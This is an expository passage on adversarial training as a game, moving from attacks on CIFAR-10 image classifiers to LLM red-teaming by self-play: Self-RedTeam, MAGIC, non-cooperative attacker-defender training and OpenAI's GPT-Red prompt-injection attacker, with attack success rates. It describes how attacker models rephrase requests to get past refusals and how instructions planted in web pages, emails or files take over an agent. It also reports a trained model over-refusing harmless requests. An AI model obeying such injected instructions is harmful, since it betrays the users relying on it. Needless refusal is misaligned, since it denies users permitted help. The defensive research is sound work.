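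With suitable scaling, the cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error. Lowering it is a sensible aim for the defender, but an attacker who raises it doesn't necessarily raise the error. In a version of Robey and colleagues' example with ten classes, one change to the input leaves the right class with a probability of 11%, another class with 9%, and the rest with 10% each. The network is still right, though the loss is 2.21. A second change gives the right class 49% and a wrong class 51%, which makes the network wrong with a loss of 0.71. An attacker who maximised the loss would choose the first change, which doesn't cause an error.

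Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class. A positive difference means the network is wrong. The defender still minimises the cross-entropy, so the players have different objectives.

This makes the game non-zero-sum in form, but both objectives stand in for the same error rate, which the attacker wants to raise and the defender wants to lower. Robey and colleagues don't question that assumption about the attacker, so their model fits a fraudster with its own interests no better than the original model does.

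They also claim that the usual surrogate removes all guarantees of robustness, which seems too strong. If the cross-entropy stays below log 2 (about 0.69) for every allowed change, the right class has a probability above one half, so the network is always right. The bound is of little use when the loss is higher, as it must be for every image that an attack gets the network to misclassify.

They compared training methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of test images that each network classified correctly without an attack and under a strong attack called APGD. The "best" network is the version that scored highest on separate validation data during training, and the "final" network is the version at the end of training.

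| Attack used in training | No attack, best | APGD, best | APGD, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 1 step | 81.96% | 41.56% | 0.00% |
| Cross-entropy, 10 steps | 83.71% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| New objective, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| New objective, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

With ten steps, the new objective largely prevents robustness from falling late in training. But a developer who keeps the best version gets almost the same robustness from either objective, so the flaw in the surrogate seems to matter less in practice than the example suggests.

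The first row shows how much the worst-case guarantee depends on finding the worst change. The final network classified 94% of images correctly against the one-step attack it had trained on, but none against APGD.

Robey and colleagues' method can also test trained networks. On nine highly robust networks, its accuracy estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that takes more steps. An existing attack that targets particular wrong classes did at least as well as the new method on all nine, with the same number of steps.

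### Training a language model against itself

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and some users look for wordings that get around the refusals. Researchers now often train a second model, the attacker, to find such wordings. A numerical limit on changes, like *ε*, doesn't work well for text because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, so researchers may use a judge model to check that the rewritten request keeps its original intent. They write the attacker model's reward, so they know its payoffs exactly, but real attackers may have different goals.

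In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a single model as both attacker and defender in a system called Self-RedTeam. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers it. The defender gains if its answer is harmless, and gains again if it refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one. It loses the same amounts if it does the opposite. The attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's, apart from bonuses for following the required format and preserving the request's intent.

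Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum part of this game, the defender answers every prompt safely, as judged by the reward model. They assume that an unsafe answer scores −1 and a refusal scores zero. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium payoff would be at most −1. But the defender could get at least zero by refusing everything, so this couldn't be an equilibrium.

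The proof depends on the attacker being rewarded for unsafe answers. An attacker with a different payoff might never send the dangerous prompt, and the defender could then still answer that prompt unsafely in equilibrium. Liu and colleagues also say the theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. They interpret the bonuses as approximate limits on the players' strategies, which lets them keep the zero-sum argument.

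The experiments covered five models. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, training against an adaptive attacker cut the share of disguised harmful requests that succeeded on the WildJailbreak benchmark from 74.2% to 37.2%. Training on a fixed set of attacks cut it only to 50.5%. Even with the adaptive attacker, the defender was still far from the theorem's perfectly safe equilibrium.

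### A guarantee that doesn't need the attacker's payoffs

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train separate models for the attacker and defender, and the attacker moves first. They use subgame-perfect equilibrium, as Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues did for spam, so the defender must give its best answer even to prompts that the attacker never sends. They define an answer as safe if its reward is at least zero. If every prompt has a safe fallback answer, the defender's best answer must therefore also be safe.

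This guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's payoffs, although they train the attacker on the negative of the defender's reward plus a bonus for correct formatting. It also applies to every answer the defender might give. As Wen and colleagues point out, Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees safety only on average when the defender randomises, so good answers could offset an occasional unsafe one.

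Computing such an equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. Wen and colleagues approximate it by training one model while the other stays fixed, then switching. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 70.1% to 19.8%, compared with 44.2% for Self-RedTeam. They used the same judge model to train the defender and to score these results, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge. In a separate test with a different judge, two automated attack methods succeeded 25% and 36% of the time, down from 44% and 64%.

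Training the attacker alongside the defender mainly made the defender refuse fewer reasonable requests. It answered 94.5% of the harmless questions in one test, compared with 81.2% for a defender trained against a frozen attacker. Training them together didn't make the defender refuse more attacks. Only 12.7% of the attacks in another test, WildJailbreak, succeeded against the defender trained with the frozen attacker.

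### Different payoffs for the two models

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the game between attacker and defender shouldn't be zero-sum. An attacker whose reward is the negative of the defender's can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal, and is useless to someone who wants help with a crime. They therefore reward the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or turns away a harmless one. This is probably closer to what real attackers want, though few would care whether the defender turns away harmless requests.

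The game also penalises both models for moving too far from their original behaviour. Paulus and colleagues claim these penalties give the game a unique Nash equilibrium if each model can set the probability of every possible text separately. They say the defender's best answer to each prompt doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy, and the attacker has a single best strategy against those answers.

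The argument has a gap, because their formula for the defender's best answer includes the original request and whether it was harmful, while the defender sees only the rewritten prompt. A locksmith and a burglar might send the same question, and the best answer would then depend on how often each of them asks it, which depends on the attacker's strategy. Like a player in one of Harsanyi's games, the defender has to respond without knowing the other player's type.

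In their tests, the share of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 69.6% to 8.5%, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. The share was 16.6% with a fixed attacker, so training the attacker did reduce successful attacks here, unlike in Wen and colleagues' experiment. For Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, successful attacks fell from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the model also answered only 69.9% of the benchmark's harmless requests, down from 98.8%.

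These results don't isolate the effect of the payoffs, because Paulus and colleagues also used separate models and had the judge compare pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, 16.8% of attacks succeeded against Self-RedTeam's Qwen model and 4.7% against theirs. A version with their payoffs and separate models, but with individual scores and a different training algorithm, let through 14.9%, so most of the improvement on that test came from something other than the payoffs.

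### Many defenders and one attacker

OpenAI has used this kind of training on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model trained mainly to carry out prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file to take control of a model that reads it. The attacker gets a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender gets one for ignoring the planted instructions and completing the user's task. These payoffs usually aren't opposites. If the defender resists the attack but fails at the task, neither model gets a reward.

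Rules about what the attacker may change replace *ε*. The attacker can typically alter one search result or other tool response, or a few unprivileged files, and it gets no reward for an invalid attack. It can also try a limited number of attacks on the defender before submitting one. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, though the attacker often sees the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. Like Lowd and Meek's spammer, the attacker can learn from these trials without knowing the defender's payoffs.

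In early experiments, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks when it faced only one defender, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many different models. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one model didn't always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses.

Their evidence comes from measurements rather than a theorem about equilibrium. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly on attacks from GPT-Red, then tested it in scenarios excluded from training. In one, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded. In other tests with unfamiliar tasks or stronger attacks, the model's average rate of resisting attacks ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

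After Wallace and colleagues corrected a grading error, their results showed that GPT-5.6 had also resisted every attack in a collection that people had written for a 2025 competition. This is useful evidence that the training carries over to human attacks, but those people couldn't adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find new kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't try.
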